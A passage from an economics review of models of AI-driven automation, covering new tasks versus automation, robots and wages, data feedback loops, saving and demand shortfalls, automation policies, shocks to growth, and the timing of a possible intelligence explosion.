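|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| 60% | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 9 | 0.1 |

If R is above A, creating new tasks for people becomes relatively more profitable each time they lose tasks to machines. Automating one more task saves 24 percent of its cost when people do 80 percent of tasks, but only 5 percent when they do half. If a new task takes 3.5 times as much research as a new machine, the two are equally profitable when people do 60 percent of tasks. The economy returns to that share after a burst of automation.

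This stable path requires people to have a growing advantage in newer tasks and R to be above A. Automation must also be the easier kind of research. In this example, it must be at least 1.5 times as easy, or nobody would automate anything. Under these conditions, machines take over old tasks as fast as inventors create new ones, and growth equals γ times the share of tasks that are new each year. If γ = 1 and 2 percent of tasks are new each year, the economy grows by 2 percent a year, and people do each task for 30 years before a machine takes over.

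### When machines are cheap enough to do everything

When R is below A, automation speeds itself up, because the fewer tasks people do, the less profitable a new task is relative to another machine. Below a human share of 45 percent, new tasks lose money, because a machine does the old task for less than a person does the new one. Unless new tasks are much easier to invent than machines, automation continues until machines do every task. Acemoglu and Restrepo find the same division in the full model, where all tasks end up automated if capital is cheap enough relative to wages.

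R is above A when an economy run entirely by machines would be a bad investment. If capital wears out at 6 percent a year and investors want 5 percent interest, R is 11 percent. The fully automated economies in the third section produced between one third and twice the value of their capital each year, or 3 to 18 times what investors would need. If machines that could do all work became available at costs similar to those in that section, new tasks would not stop full automation in this model.

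A higher saving rate pushes in the same direction by making capital more plentiful. Acemoglu finds in *Capital and Wages* (2024) that a higher rate leads to more automation, which at first lowers wages and later slows their growth. In a research brief about their joint model, Acemoglu and Restrepo call the force towards balance powerful, but not guaranteed to be powerful enough.

### Better machines can offset more automation

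Labour's share can also hold steady without new tasks. Benjamin Jones and Liu (2024), in *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change*, separate two kinds of progress in machines: they take over more tasks, and they get better at the tasks they already do. If tasks are complements, these have opposite effects on capital's share of income. With ε = 0.5, the previous section's production function gives

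capital's income / labour's income = (f/(1−f))² × L/(Z × K)

where f is the share of tasks that machines do and Z is how productive they are. Suppose capital starts with a third of income and f rises from 50 to 55 percent. Capital's share then rises to 43 percent. A 49 percent improvement in the machines brings it back to a third, because firms spend less on tasks that have become cheap.

Jones and Liu show that the two kinds of progress together can produce balanced growth. This is surprising because the economist Hirofumi Uzawa proved that technology on a balanced growth path must act as if it multiplied labour alone, and in Jones and Liu's model all progress is in machines. Automation still acts as if it multiplied labour because it concentrates people on fewer tasks.

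Wages may help to steady labour's share of income, even as its share of tasks keeps shrinking. Better machines make labour relatively more expensive, so firms automate tasks where machines were previously slightly too costly, and this raises capital's share of income again.

### When high wages make robots pay

Wages could even bring about full automation with robots that never improve. Trammell and Korinek build a simple model of this on an argument in Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*:

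Y = A × (zK)^α × (L + θ(1−z)K)^(1−α)

A is again general technology, z is the share of capital used as equipment, and the rest is robots. One unit of robot capital does the work of θ people, so replacing one person takes 1/θ units of robot capital.

Turning a little equipment into robots loses α × Y/(zK) of output per unit of capital. It gains (1−α) × Y × θ/(L + θ(1−z)K), the value of the extra labour. Firms own no robots at first, so z = 1, and the gain exceeds the loss once

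K/L > α/((1−α) × θ)

If α is one third, robots become profitable when equipment per worker is worth more than half the price of a robot. The table assumes that equipment per worker starts at $200,000 and grows by 2 percent a year.

| Price of a robot that can do any job | Years until it pays, constant price | Years until it pays, price falling 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 46 | 13 |
| $10 million | 163 | 45 |

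Past the threshold, output is proportional to K + L/θ, so growth speeds up as in the third section. Adding capital also no longer raises wages, because investors now add robots as well as equipment. Trammell and Korinek conclude that if machines can do all work, however expensive they are, rising wages will eventually make the machines profitable.

But the argument depends on technology helping robots as much as people. Suppose instead that workers become 2 percent more productive relative to robots each year, as they might if new tasks kept suiting people better. The threshold for equipment per worker then also rises by 2 percent a year, and an economy whose equipment per worker grows at that rate never reaches it. Hanson's conclusion therefore differs from Acemoglu and Restrepo's mainly because their models make different assumptions about relative productivity. In both models, firms automate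 more when wages are high, so evidence that firms do this doesn't favor either one.

### Production that yields data

*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) describes a loop that starts with data generated by production, such as recordings of how people drive or handle legal cases. Developers use the data to train AI systems, firms use the systems to automate more tasks, and the extra output generates more data. Because human work also generates data, workers in effect train the systems that replace them. The loop needs neither inventors nor cheaper robots. Jones and Tonetti's loop depends on new ideas instead.

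Let D be the stock of data on each task. A machine's productivity is D^η, where η lies between zero and one, so each further doubling of data helps by the same percentage. If all tasks are alike and a person produces one unit a year, the model reduces to

Y = D^η × K + L

dD/dt = Y

People's share of tasks is L/Y. With a fixed amount of capital, dD/dt eventually becomes proportional to D^η. In the one-variable loop from the first section, this makes x equal to η − 1, which is negative, so growth fades. Automation also slows down. At η = 0.2, the value Farboodi and colleagues use in their simulations, people's share halves each time the total elapsed time increases sixteenfold. If people did 10 percent of tasks after 10 years, they would still do 5 percent after 160 years.

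Capital accumulation changes the result completely. Each unit of output adds one unit of data and, before wear, s units of capital, where s is the saving rate. Capital therefore ends up roughly proportional to data, at K = s × D, and

dD/dt ≈ s × D^(1+η)

Now x equals η, and growth explodes however little the data help. Farboodi and colleagues prove that output reaches infinity at a finite date if the saving rate stays above some positive floor. As in the two-equation model, depreciation only delays the explosion, because data do not wear out either. When data are growing by 10 percent a year in this phase, output reaches infinity in 50 years if η is 0.2 and in 200 years if it is 0.05.

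The floor on saving is fairly easy to meet in the model. If one percent more consumption makes people value an additional unit 2 percent less, and η is 0.2, the saving rate of households that plan ahead approaches 42 percent.

The weaker assumptions concern data. Driving the same road for the millionth time probably teaches an AI system very little, yet in the model it adds as much data as the first trip. Farboodi and colleagues take the form D^η from scaling laws, which relate an AI model's errors to the amount of training data, and they acknowledge that linking fewer errors to higher productivity requires a substantial assumption. Scaling laws also usually include some error that no amount of data removes. If this error caps machines' productivity, data alone can't produce an explosion, and growth settles at an exponential rate that depends on saving and the cap.

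When tasks differ, complementarity hurts wages because it makes the economy produce more of the tasks that machines do badly, which generates the data needed to automate them. With fixed capital, people eventually lose almost all tasks and wages stagnate if ε is at most 1/η (5 in this example). If ε is higher and tasks differ enough in how much they gain from data, capital concentrates on a few data-rich tasks. People keep many of the others, and their wages grow without limit. This exception disappears if data on each task help with every other task, even if only indirectly, through a long chain of similar tasks.

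### Can people keep their lead in new work?

The case for self-correction depends on people having an advantage in new tasks. If machines gained as much from newer tasks as people do, γ would be zero in the simplified model. The savings would then be −μ/h for automation and μ/h for new tasks, so only one of them could be positive. Depending on the price of capital, machines would either take over every task or take over no more, with no stable mixture in between.

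Farboodi and colleagues attribute people's advantage in new tasks to their ability to learn from far fewer examples than today's AI systems, since a new task has no data yet. The advantage may not last, because people's work on the task produces the data that machines need. How long this takes depends on whether data from older tasks carry over. If they carry over well, an AI system might do the new task from the start.

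On a steady path, people's share of tasks equals the share of tasks that are new each year multiplied by this delay, the number of years before machines take over a new task. If 2 percent of tasks are new each year, people do 60 percent of tasks with a delay of 30 years, 20 percent with a delay of ten years, and 2 percent with a delay of one year. With a one-year delay, 60 percent of all tasks would have to be new every year to keep people's share at 60 percent.

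Even if machines matched every human ability, people could still have an advantage in work where customers care who does it. Trammell and Korinek cite Korinek's conjecture that such work might include childcare, sports, the arts, religious services and the oversight of AI. They also note that people still spend money on horses and sailboats, long after motors replaced them in most uses. Even so, labour's share of income would fall if spending on human work grew more slowly than output.

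### What the record of new work shows

David Autor and colleagues, in *New Frontiers* (2024), traced job titles through American census records and found that about 60 percent of workers in 2018 had jobs that did not exist in 1940. New kinds of work appeared mostly where technology added to what an occupation could offer or where demand for the occupation grew, and emerged more slowly in occupations exposed to automation. This is consistent with Acemoglu and Restrepo, since workers displaced from one occupation may make new tasks cheaper in another, but it means the correction has to work across the economy.

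Acemoglu and Restrepo's later paper *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) estimates both forces for the United States.

| Period | Labour demand lost to automation, per year | Labour demand gained from new tasks, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–1987 | 0.48% | 0.47% |
| 1987–2017 | 0.70% | 0.35% |

The first four decades look like a self-correcting economy. In the next three, automation sped up and the creation of new tasks slowed, the opposite of what self-correction would produce. However, the estimates are indirect. They count unexplained falls in an industry's labour share as automation and unexplained rises as new tasks, so a fall caused by growing market power could be counted as automation. The correction might also take longer than 30 years, but then it would do little to offset much faster automation.

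All of this evidence comes from a time when each machine had to be designed for its task. It shows that people found new work when machines could not easily be adapted to do that work, but it is a weak guide to the effects of systems that can learn a new task from examples.

### Telling the two apart

Faster growth would not prove that automation speeds itself up, because a self-correcting economy can also grow faster for a while after a wave of automation. Other measurements distinguish the two cases more clearly.

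| Measurement | Self-correcting economy | Self-accelerating economy |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share after a burst of automation | Falls, then recovers | Keeps falling |
| Research when labour becomes cheaper | Shifts towards work for people | Stays on automation |
| Output per unit of capital | Returns to its old level | Keeps rising |
| Delay before machines take over new tasks | Stays about the same | Keeps getting shorter |

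Labour's share is the easiest to measure, but it falls at first in both economies, so it can only distinguish them late. The delay between a task's creation and its automation could distinguish them earlier. Researchers could estimate this delay by comparing the dates when new job titles appear with the dates when firms first use machines for most of that work. If the delay shrank from decades to a few years, that would be a serious warning even while labour's share still looked normal, because most people would still be doing tasks created long ago.

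## Can falling wages, saving or spending make the economy shrink?

Lower wages do not directly reduce what an economy can produce, but they could do so indirectly. Workers save part of their wages, which pays for new machines, and spend the rest, which gives firms customers. If automation cut wages far enough, the economy might have too little saving or spending.

Both arguments require total wages to fall, which happens only if automation reduces labour's share of income proportionally faster than it raises output. *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (Tabarrok, 2026) compares growth of 2 percent a year without AI to 5 percent with it. After ten years, labour's share could fall from 60 to about 45 percent and workers as a group would still earn as much as they would have without AI. With growth of 10 percent, the share could fall to 28 percent.

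### When only workers save

*Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* (Sachs and Kotlikoff, 2012) models people who live for two periods. Smart machines replace young, unskilled workers but make older, skilled workers more productive. The young earn less, so they save less and invest less in their own skills. The next generation starts work with fewer machines and skills, which lowers its wages further.

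In a simplified example, each generation works when young, saves half of its wages and lives off its savings when old. These savings make up the next period's entire capital stock, K, which wears out by the end of that period. Output is initially 3 × K^(1/3), and workers earn two thirds of it. Automation changes output to 3.3 × K^(1/2), which immediately raises it by 10 percent but cuts workers' share to one half.

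| Generation | Capital | Output | Wages | Saved for the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 1.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| First | 1.00 | 3.30 | 1.65 | 0.83 |
| Second | 0.83 | 3.00 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| Third | 0.75 | 2.86 | 1.43 | 0.71 |
| Long run | 0.68 | 2.72 | 1.36 | 0.68 |

The gain in output disappears within one generation. Output ends 9 percent below its starting level, and wages end 32 percent below theirs. Total consumption ends 2 percent higher because less output goes into new capital, but people now consume 0.68 when young and 1.36 when old, instead of 1 in each period. They are worse off, given the preferences that lead them to save half their wages at any interest rate. People who are already old when automation arrives clearly gain, because their savings return 1.65 instead of 1.

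The decline stops because the loop strength is only one half. Sachs and Kotlikoff also find that the process stabilises, though each generation may be worse off than its parents until then.

A larger productivity gain changes the result:

| Immediate gain in output | Long-run output | Long-run wages |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 15% | Lower | Lower |
| 15% to 33% | Higher | Lower |
| More than 33% | Higher | Higher |

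Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015), in *Robots*, report a similar pattern, which they call a "noisy U". In some versions of their model, small improvements in robots leave people worse off in the long run, while large ones leave them better off. Harm is more likely when people save little, when buyers readily switch between goods that robots can make and goods they can't, and when workers depend heavily on traditional equipment.

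The government could prevent the decline by moving income between generations. In the example, a 21 percent tax on the income of the old, paid to the young, brings the income of the young back to 2.00. The young save 1.00 again, output stays at 3.30, and every generation consumes as much as before when young and 30 percent more when old. Sachs and Kotlikoff also find that a suitable policy lets all generations gain.

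The result depends mostly on the assumption that the old spend everything they have. Under this assumption, if machines did all the work, wages would be zero, so nobody would save or replace the machines as they wore out. If the old instead left at least 11 percent of their income to the next generation, both before and after automation, output would not fall in the long run.

### Boom and bust in software

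*Robots Are Us* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2015) describes a different path to decline, in which the economy first booms. Workers in the model write code that lasts, and firms combine it with capital to make goods. An invention such as the silicon chip then makes code cheaper to maintain.

Suppose firms use 100 programs and a fifth of them become obsolete each year, so programmers write 20 new ones. Then an invention halves the rate of obsolescence. Each program is now worth more, and firms want 150. Programmers have 50 extra programs to write, so their pay rises and they save more, which adds to the boom. But once firms have 150 programs, they need only 15 new ones a year, a quarter fewer than before the invention. Programmers' pay falls, and their saving and the capital stock fall with it.

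The boom and bust occurs because code lasts. For the decline to last, the loss of saving must also outweigh the benefit of having more code. Kotlikoff applies the argument to AI in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, writing that code is limiting people's ability to demand what code can supply. The decline in the original model comes from a shortage of capital, although his wording suggests a shortage of customers.

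Workers' skills can shrink, just as the stock of machines can. Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026) study automation of the junior jobs in which people learn to do senior ones. Junior wages fall and senior wages rise, so careers that require experience pay off later, and fewer people choose them. If the machines are only just good enough to be worth using, further small improvements lower output in the long run, because workers move to a traditional sector where they produce less. This decline can happen without low saving or weak spending, and people who receive large inheritances could not prevent it by investing more. It depends on firms still needing experienced people, so it applies better to partial automation than to a fully automated economy.

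### Why owners might keep investing

Trammell and Korinek argue that with standard preferences, saving would stay high enough for growth to continue. Automation moves income from workers to the owners of capital, but it also raises the return on capital, which gives those owners a reason to reinvest.

Economists describe this choice with the Euler equation. A household that plans ahead saves until its last dollar is worth as much to it later, with interest, as it would be today. If one percent more consumption makes an extra dollar 2 percent less valuable, then

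growth of consumption = (return on saving − impatience) / 2

Impatience is the yearly rate at which people discount enjoyment just because it comes later. With a return of 5 percent and impatience of 1 percent, consumption grows by 2 percent a year. A higher return makes people postpone more consumption, so consumption grows faster.

The next table applies the equation to the third section's economy in which machines do all the work and 6 percent of them wear out each year.

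| Yearly output per unit of capital | Return after wear | Growth if people save 24% | Growth if they follow the Euler equation | Saving rate they choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4% | −3.6% | 1.5% | 75% |
| 1/3 | 27% | 2% | 13% | 58% |
| 1 | 94% | 18% | 47% | 53% |

As returns become very high, the saving rate approaches one half. If an extra dollar lost 4 percent of its value instead of 2 percent, the rate would approach one quarter. Even people who gain little from being richer later would therefore save a good part of their income.

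Returns also have to stay high as people save more. Trammell explains in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that they largely do if capital can keep adding value without more labour, because one person's saving then hardly lowers what other owners of capital earn.

The argument fails if those conditions don't hold. Where human tasks or scarce resources remain bottlenecks, more capital lowers the return and growth stops, as in Solow's model. Owners must also expect to keep the return. In the first row of the table, a tax of 75 percent on the return would leave savers with 1 percent, equal to their impatience, so growth would drop to zero. The same would happen if owners feared losing three quarters of the return to theft or expropriation.

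Most importantly, the people who receive the income must care about the distant future. In the example with two generations, automation doubles the long-run return on capital. But the income goes to the old, who have no reason to save it, leaving little for the young, who do. Real owners of capital fall somewhere between these two groups, since many leave large fortunes to their heirs, and companies reinvest profits on behalf of shareholders of all ages.

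*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) therefore assigns separate saving rates to wages and profits, an approach that goes back to the economist Nicholas Kaldor in the 1950s. With separate rates, the model can be used to test whether saving out of profits alone could finance further automation. In the table's economy, owners can prevent a decline just by replacing worn-out machines. Replacing them takes 18 percent of output if a machine produces a third of its value each year, and 6 percent if it produces its full value.

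Automation could also shrink the capital stock by making existing equipment obsolete. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (May 2026) models an economy with unequal households. Output, capital and consumption all rise in its optimistic case, which combines larger productivity gains with much less obsolescence than in the model's starting assumptions. A separate check is needed to tell whether poor, low-skilled households also gain.

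### Growth of 11.7 or 2.2 percent

In one simulation from Fernández-Villaverde's *Saving for the Machines* (2026), the economy grows 11.7 percent a year if households choose their saving optimally, and 2.2 percent if saving stays at 23 percent of output (EconoTimes, *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%*, 2026). Technology follows the same path in both cases, so the difference comes from saving. These growth rates are for 2045, according to El Financiero's *La factura anticipada* (2026).

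The gap is about the same as in the middle row of the Euler table, where growth is 13 or 2 percent, and the mechanism is similar. According to El Financiero, households still reinvest roughly the same fraction of their capital income as today. But capital income becomes a much larger share of total income, so saving would have to exceed half of output.

The lower figure is still ordinary growth. If people save as they do now, automation in this model doesn't produce a boom. Output would shrink only if saving fell well below its present rate, as it does in the models where only workers save.

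Fast growth would not protect everyone. EconoTimes reports that hand-to-mouth households, which own no capital, suffer a loss equivalent to between two fifths and two thirds of their consumption. Keeping their consumption on its earlier trend would temporarily take up to a fifth of output.

In the model, the short-term interest rate does not move on the day people learn of the coming automation, because the stock of machines has not yet changed. The inflation-adjusted ten-year rate jumps by 4 to 8.5 percentage points and the thirty-year rate by 14 to 28 points, because people want to spend their future wealth now and will wait only for a high return.

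Bond markets show nothing like this. The American ten-year rate after inflation was about 2.75 percent in October 2026. El Financiero reports that between March and October the two-year rate rose by 1.57 points, the ten-year rate by 0.74 and the thirty-year rate by 0.42. Short rates rose most, the reverse of the model's pattern. Investors evidently do not expect an automation boom of this kind, or do not expect it soon, though they could be wrong. The model's ten-year rate before the shock is 5.1 percent, nearly twice the actual figure, so the exact size of its jumps is less reliable than their direction.

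### The AI Layoff Trap

Second, the economy can shrink if customers spend less. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) describes firms that each gain by replacing workers, even though all lose when those workers stop buying.

In the game, several identical firms in one industry decide at the same time how much work to automate. Suppose a worker costs $100 per task and AI costs $30, so automation saves $70 before integration costs. A displaced worker recovers 30 percent of the lost wage from a new job or from benefits, and would have spent half of the other $70 on the industry's products. Each automated task therefore reduces the industry's sales by $35. The cost of integrating AI rises steadily from zero for the easiest task to $100 for the hardest.

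If all firms decided together, they would count the full $35 and automate until the integration cost reached $35, which happens at 35 percent of tasks. But with seven firms, each bears only a seventh of the lost sales, or $5. It automates until the integration cost reaches $65, at 65 percent of tasks. In general,

share automated = (cost saving − lost sales / number of firms) / integration cost of the hardest task

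No firm's best choice depends on what the others do, so seeing the problem coming does not help.

| Number of firms | Share of tasks automated | Gain in profit per task | Fall in workers' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, or all acting together | 35% | $6.10 | 25% |
| 2 | 53% | $4.60 | 37% |
| 7 | 65% | $1.60 | 46% |
| Very many | 70% | $0 | 49% |

With very many firms, competition eliminates the entire gain. Owners can even end up poorer than without AI. For example, if AI costs $80 per task and all tasks are equally easy to automate, each of two or more firms automates everything to save $20 per task. But the industry loses $35 in sales for each automated task, which is more than the firms save.

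Better AI widens the gap in this model. If a firm's machines produce more than human workers do, the firm expects to take customers from its rivals. But the rivals expect the same, and these gains cancel out.

### Which policies change the decision

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas test six policies. The next table applies their formulas to the case of seven firms.

| Policy | Share automated | Best share for the firms together |
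|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 35% |
| Universal basic income | 65% | 35% |
| Tax on profits | 65% | 35% |
| Workers receive all profits | 61% | 35% |
| Workers recover 65% of lost wages instead of 30% | 68% | 53% |
| Four of the seven firms agree to hold back | 50% in those four | 35% |
| Tax of $30 per automated task | 35% | 35% |

A basic income raises every firm's sales whether or not the firm automates, so it does not affect the decision to automate. A tax on profits takes the same fraction of the gain from automating as of the loss, so it does not affect the decision either. Retraining narrows the gap by making displacement less harmful, but also makes more automation desirable. An agreement works only for the firms that join, and each of them has a reason to break it.

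The automation tax charges a firm for the $30 in sales that its six rivals lose. The government could spend the revenue on retraining, and a lower tax would then be enough. However, a tax in one country might push automation abroad. The government would also need to know which tasks each firm has automated, and these seem hard to count when AI does part of nearly every job.

### Where the money goes

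In the basic model of *The AI Layoff Trap*, a machine produces exactly as much as the person it replaces, so physical output never falls, although spending, prices and profits do. The model therefore explains excessive automation, but it would need further assumptions to explain a shrinking economy.

Falling prices also help people who still have money to spend. If sales revenue falls by a fifth and the quantity sold stays the same, each dollar buys a quarter more. Part of the firms' loss is therefore a gain for their customers, which is missed when we only add up wages and profits in dollars. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge this for the case of more productive AI. The real waste in the model is that people sit idle while firms pay for machines to do the same work.

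Even if owners spent half of their profits on the industry's products, firms would still automate 61 percent of tasks instead of 35. But this calculation treats every dollar spent outside the industry as lost. Of the $100 a firm no longer pays a worker, $30 goes to an AI supplier, some goes to the engineers who integrate the system, and the rest goes to owners or customers. All of it is income to someone in the wider economy. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that looking at a single industry understates the problem because laid-off workers cut their spending everywhere. By the same logic, the people who receive the money instead can spend it everywhere. Total demand falls only if they neither consume nor invest it.

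According to El Financiero, capital spending by five large technology companies was on course to rise from 1.3 percent of American output in 2025 to 2.4 percent in 2026. *Monetary Policy during Technological Transformation* (Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan, 2026) finds that spending on a new technology, including labour-saving automation, raises demand and inflation before the productivity gains arrive.

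Krugman argues in *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?* that data centres divert capital from uses that employ far more people. A centre that costs $8.2 billion needs 50 to 150 workers once it is running, while the same capital elsewhere would support more than 10,000 jobs. His argument concerns wages rather than total spending. He expects workers to have lower pay and less bargaining power, but he does not expect ten million more people to be unemployed.

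Lower wages would in turn discourage automation. If the wage in the example fell from $100 to $50 while other costs stayed the same, the seven firms would automate only 18 percent of tasks. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider this a poor remedy, because workers keep their jobs only if their wages fall nearly to the cost of the machines.

### Central banks and governments

Spending can still fall short for a time, since owners spend a smaller part of their income than workers do and investment may not fill the gap. Fornaro and Wolf (2026) model this case for the whole economy in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*. In their model, automation raises what firms could produce but shifts income away from workers. Because wages adjust slowly, the fall in demand leads to unemployment. Actual output then falls while productivity rises, so the economy shrinks, unlike in the layoff game.

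A central bank can turn the slump into a boom by cutting interest rates. Firms then invest more, and Patria.cz's *Monetární i fiskální politika budou muset reagovat na důsledky umělé inteligence* reports that after some years even workers consume more, because the rise in output outweighs the fall in their share. But full employment requires lower wages relative to prices, so if firms do not cut pay, prices have to rise. The bank may then have to choose between inflation and unemployment even as productivity grows quickly. Later, weak spending by workers may push the interest rate needed for full employment below zero, where ordinary rate cuts no longer work. Fornaro and Wolf therefore favour employment subsidies, which let firms hire more people without a rise in prices.

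A shortage of saving and a shortage of spending are close to opposites. Overlapping-generations models assume that owners of capital spend everything, while models of weak demand assume that they spend little. Interest rates show which problem an economy has, because they rise when saving is scarce and fall when spending is weak. Inflation-adjusted US rates rose in 2026, which doesn't support the idea that AI has already caused a shortage of demand.

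A lasting interest rate below zero is also unlikely when machines are highly productive. If a machine produces a third of its value each year, owners who do not want to consume can earn 27 percent by buying another one, and that purchase adds to demand. Weak spending is therefore most plausible when AI is good enough to replace workers but not to make new investment very profitable, or when people invest less because they are uncertain about the future.

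### Owners who want nothing more

Investment makes sense only if somebody eventually buys the products. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas describes a collapse in which most people have no money and the few who have money already have all they want. Firms then cut production and investment, and the economy shrinks even though it could produce more than ever.

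The standard Euler equation assumes that an extra dollar always has some value, however small. The equation breaks down if an extra dollar has no value above a certain level of consumption. Owners who have reached that level then have no reason to save at any interest rate.

Wealthy people probably never reach such a point. They can still buy land, better health and influence, build rockets or give money away, and those who want wealth for its own sake would keep investing. A group of owners would also have to stop wanting more before everyone else had any claim on what their machines make. Meanwhile, people without machines could trade with one another if they kept enough land and tools to produce something.

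If owners wanted nothing more, a government could prevent the collapse without taking anything they value. It could tax their unused income and pay it to people who would spend it, and firms would have customers again. Such payments do not change how much firms automate in the layoff game, but here the problem is that firms have stopped producing, which more spending can solve.

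## What do shocks do to a growing economy in these models?

Wars, epidemics and financial crises destroy machines, kill workers or wipe out the money needed to replace them. Whether an economy recovers from such a loss depends on the strength of its feedback loops.

### One loss, three outcomes

In Solow's model, an economy that loses a tenth of its capital keeps its workers and technology, so each remaining machine produces more. Capital grows at the rate s × Y/K − δ. On the balanced path, this equals population growth plus the growth of technology that multiplies labour, so s × Y/K equals the sum of those two rates and depreciation. If capital falls 1 percent below its path, Y/K rises by about 1 − α percent. The gap therefore closes at the yearly rate

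(1 − α) × (population growth + technology growth + depreciation)

With α = 0.4 and rates of 1, 2 and 5 percent, the gap closes at 0.6 × 8, or 4.8 percent a year, so half of it closes in about 14 years.

The table compares this recovery with what happens in the one-variable loop from the first section, with growth starting at 2 percent. It shows how far each economy is below its old path after losing a tenth of its capital, or a tenth of y in the loop.

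| Years after the loss | Solow economy | Exponential loop (x = 0) | Explosive loop (x = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 14 | 5% | 10% | 11% |
| 50 | 1% | 10% | 19% |
| 90 | 0.1% | 10% | 58% |

The shock delays both economies by about five years. The explosive economy otherwise follows its old curve, reaching infinity after 105 years instead of 100. The last column makes the damage look worse because a five-year delay means a larger gap when growth is faster. If the explosive economy suffered the same loss in year 90, when it grows by 20 percent a year, the delay would be only six or seven months.

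Automation slows the recovery because it raises α, capital's share of income. In the third section's economy with fixed land, technology growth of 1 percent a year and depreciation of 6 percent, the gap closes by 5 percent a year if capital earns a third of income, but by 1.3 percent if it earns 95 percent. The gap's half-life rises from 14 to 53 years. But the economy with the 95 percent share grows by 20 percent a year, so losing a tenth of its capital sets it back by about half a year.

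The outcome also depends on what the shock destroys. In Jones's model of research, lost technology comes back at a rate of β × g_A, or 4.3 percent a year with the American figures, because the missing ideas are easier to find. A fall in population is made up only if birth rates rise. If a tenth of all researchers died and their number then grew at its old rate, technology would end up permanently about 3 percent below its old path.

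### When a shock changes the regime

A temporary loss doesn't change a model's exponents, but it can still push an economy across a threshold. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) studies capital that grows with increasing returns but also wears out and has to cover the cost of deploying AI. Capital explodes only if it starts above a critical level. In the first section's example with depreciation, a shock had to destroy 89 percent of the economy before the economy would continue to shrink on its own. A fixed yearly cost of half a percent of the economy's initial size would lower that figure to 53 percent.

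Permanent changes can do more, but only if they change an exponent. Li and colleagues consider AI developers who move some of their automated researchers from improving AI to other work, such as safety. Their illustration uses λ = 1.4 and β = 1.01, the central estimates of a 2026 working paper by Chan and colleagues, and assumes that AI initially improves at a rate that would double its capability in 4.5 months. If no researchers are moved, capability reaches infinity after about 17 months. Permanently moving half of them delays this to 44 months but does not prevent it, because moving a constant share changes only the constant in the equation.

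Diverting a larger share of researchers to safety as AI becomes more capable changes the exponent. If developers divert 47 percent once AI is ten times as capable as today, 85 percent once it is a thousand times as capable, and so on along the same curve, growth becomes exponential. Safety research can still fall ever further behind, as it does in a case Li and colleagues construct where the explosion never comes.

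The demographic transition was a permanent change of this kind, because it lowered the exponent that had driven the earlier acceleration.

### World history as a random process

Real economies suffer many shocks, and they also have strokes of luck. Roodman therefore adds a random term to the one-variable loop. Roughly,

growth rate = c × y^x − δ + random shock

The model uses mathematics from stock option pricing. Roodman fits it to estimates of gross world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019, then simulates alternative histories from the same starting point. In a sample of twenty, one economy explodes by 3000 BCE, while others have not exploded by 5000 CE. Roodman calculates a median explosion date of 1527 directly from the fitted equation.

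The dates vary so much because early shocks cause long delays. With Roodman's exponent of 0.55, losing a tenth of output delays the explosion by about 360 years if the economy is growing by 0.03 percent a year, as it was around 5000 BCE. At 3 percent growth, the delay is less than four years.

This is also why randomness does little to weaken the model's conclusion about the future. Starting from 2019, the median date of the explosion is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way, and the probability that it never happens is about 1 in 10^69. That probability assumes the equation is correct, so it doesn't account for the chance that the equation is wrong.

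There is good evidence that the equation leaves out something important. When Roodman fits it only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 lies at the 95th percentile of the model's simulations. Output in 1870 and 1913 is also surprisingly high given the earlier data, and output since 1990 is surprisingly low. The model assumes that shocks are independent, but its errors stay in the same direction for long periods.

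The results also depend on the data. When Roodman adds yearly figures since 1950 and rough estimates back to one million BCE, the median date of the explosion moves to 2060, and an economy that starts a million years ago has a 98 percent chance of never taking off. The model gives 2175 when fitted to world population instead of output. When fitted to income per person in France, it implies the explosion should have come by 6600 BCE.

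The process also moves continuously, so it leaves out sudden catastrophes such as a nuclear war. It is a good summary of one historical pattern, the tendency of growth to rise with the size of the economy, and it shows how much the timing may have depended on chance, but it is much weaker evidence about 2047.

### A random intelligence explosion

Li and colleagues add a different kind of randomness to a loop in which AI does all AI research. Each improvement multiplies capability by a fixed factor, and the next one arrives after a random wait, which is shorter on average when AI is more capable. The threshold does not change. Capability is certain to explode, at a random date, if r is above one, and never explodes otherwise.

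That date is the sum of infinitely many waits. If each expected wait is q times the one before,

expected time to explosion = first expected wait / (1 − q)

standard deviation / expected time = √((1 − q)/(1 + q))

Suppose each improvement doubles capability and the first takes 4.5 months on average. With λ − β = 0.39, q is 2^(−0.39), or 0.76. The expected total time is 19 months, with a standard deviation of 7. If progress comes in many small steps, the short and long waits largely cancel out.

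| Each improvement multiplies capability by | Expected months to explosion | 90 percent range | Improvements needed to detect acceleration | Expected months left by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 16.7 | 15.5 to 17.9 | 130 | 10.1 |
| 1.1 | 17.0 | 13.4 to 21.0 | 30 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 19.0 | 9.7 to 31.9 | 9 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 25.2 | 6.9 to 57.0 | 5 | 0.3 |

The last two columns describe an observer who must decide whether improvements arrive at a steady or an accelerating rate, with at most a 5 percent chance of error either way. The observer sees every improvement and knows the initial rate and how strong the acceleration would be. For small steps, the observer needs to see about 3.2/ℓ^(2/3) improvements, where ℓ is the proportional rise in the arrival rate after each one. If steps are one eighth as large, the observer needs four times as many improvements, but they arrive about eight times as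 often, so acceleration is easier to detect in time when progress is gradual. If each improvement doubles capability, the observer decides after about 17 months, with less than two months left on average.

A real observer would know far less about the process, but might have other evidence, such as company records of how much research AI does.

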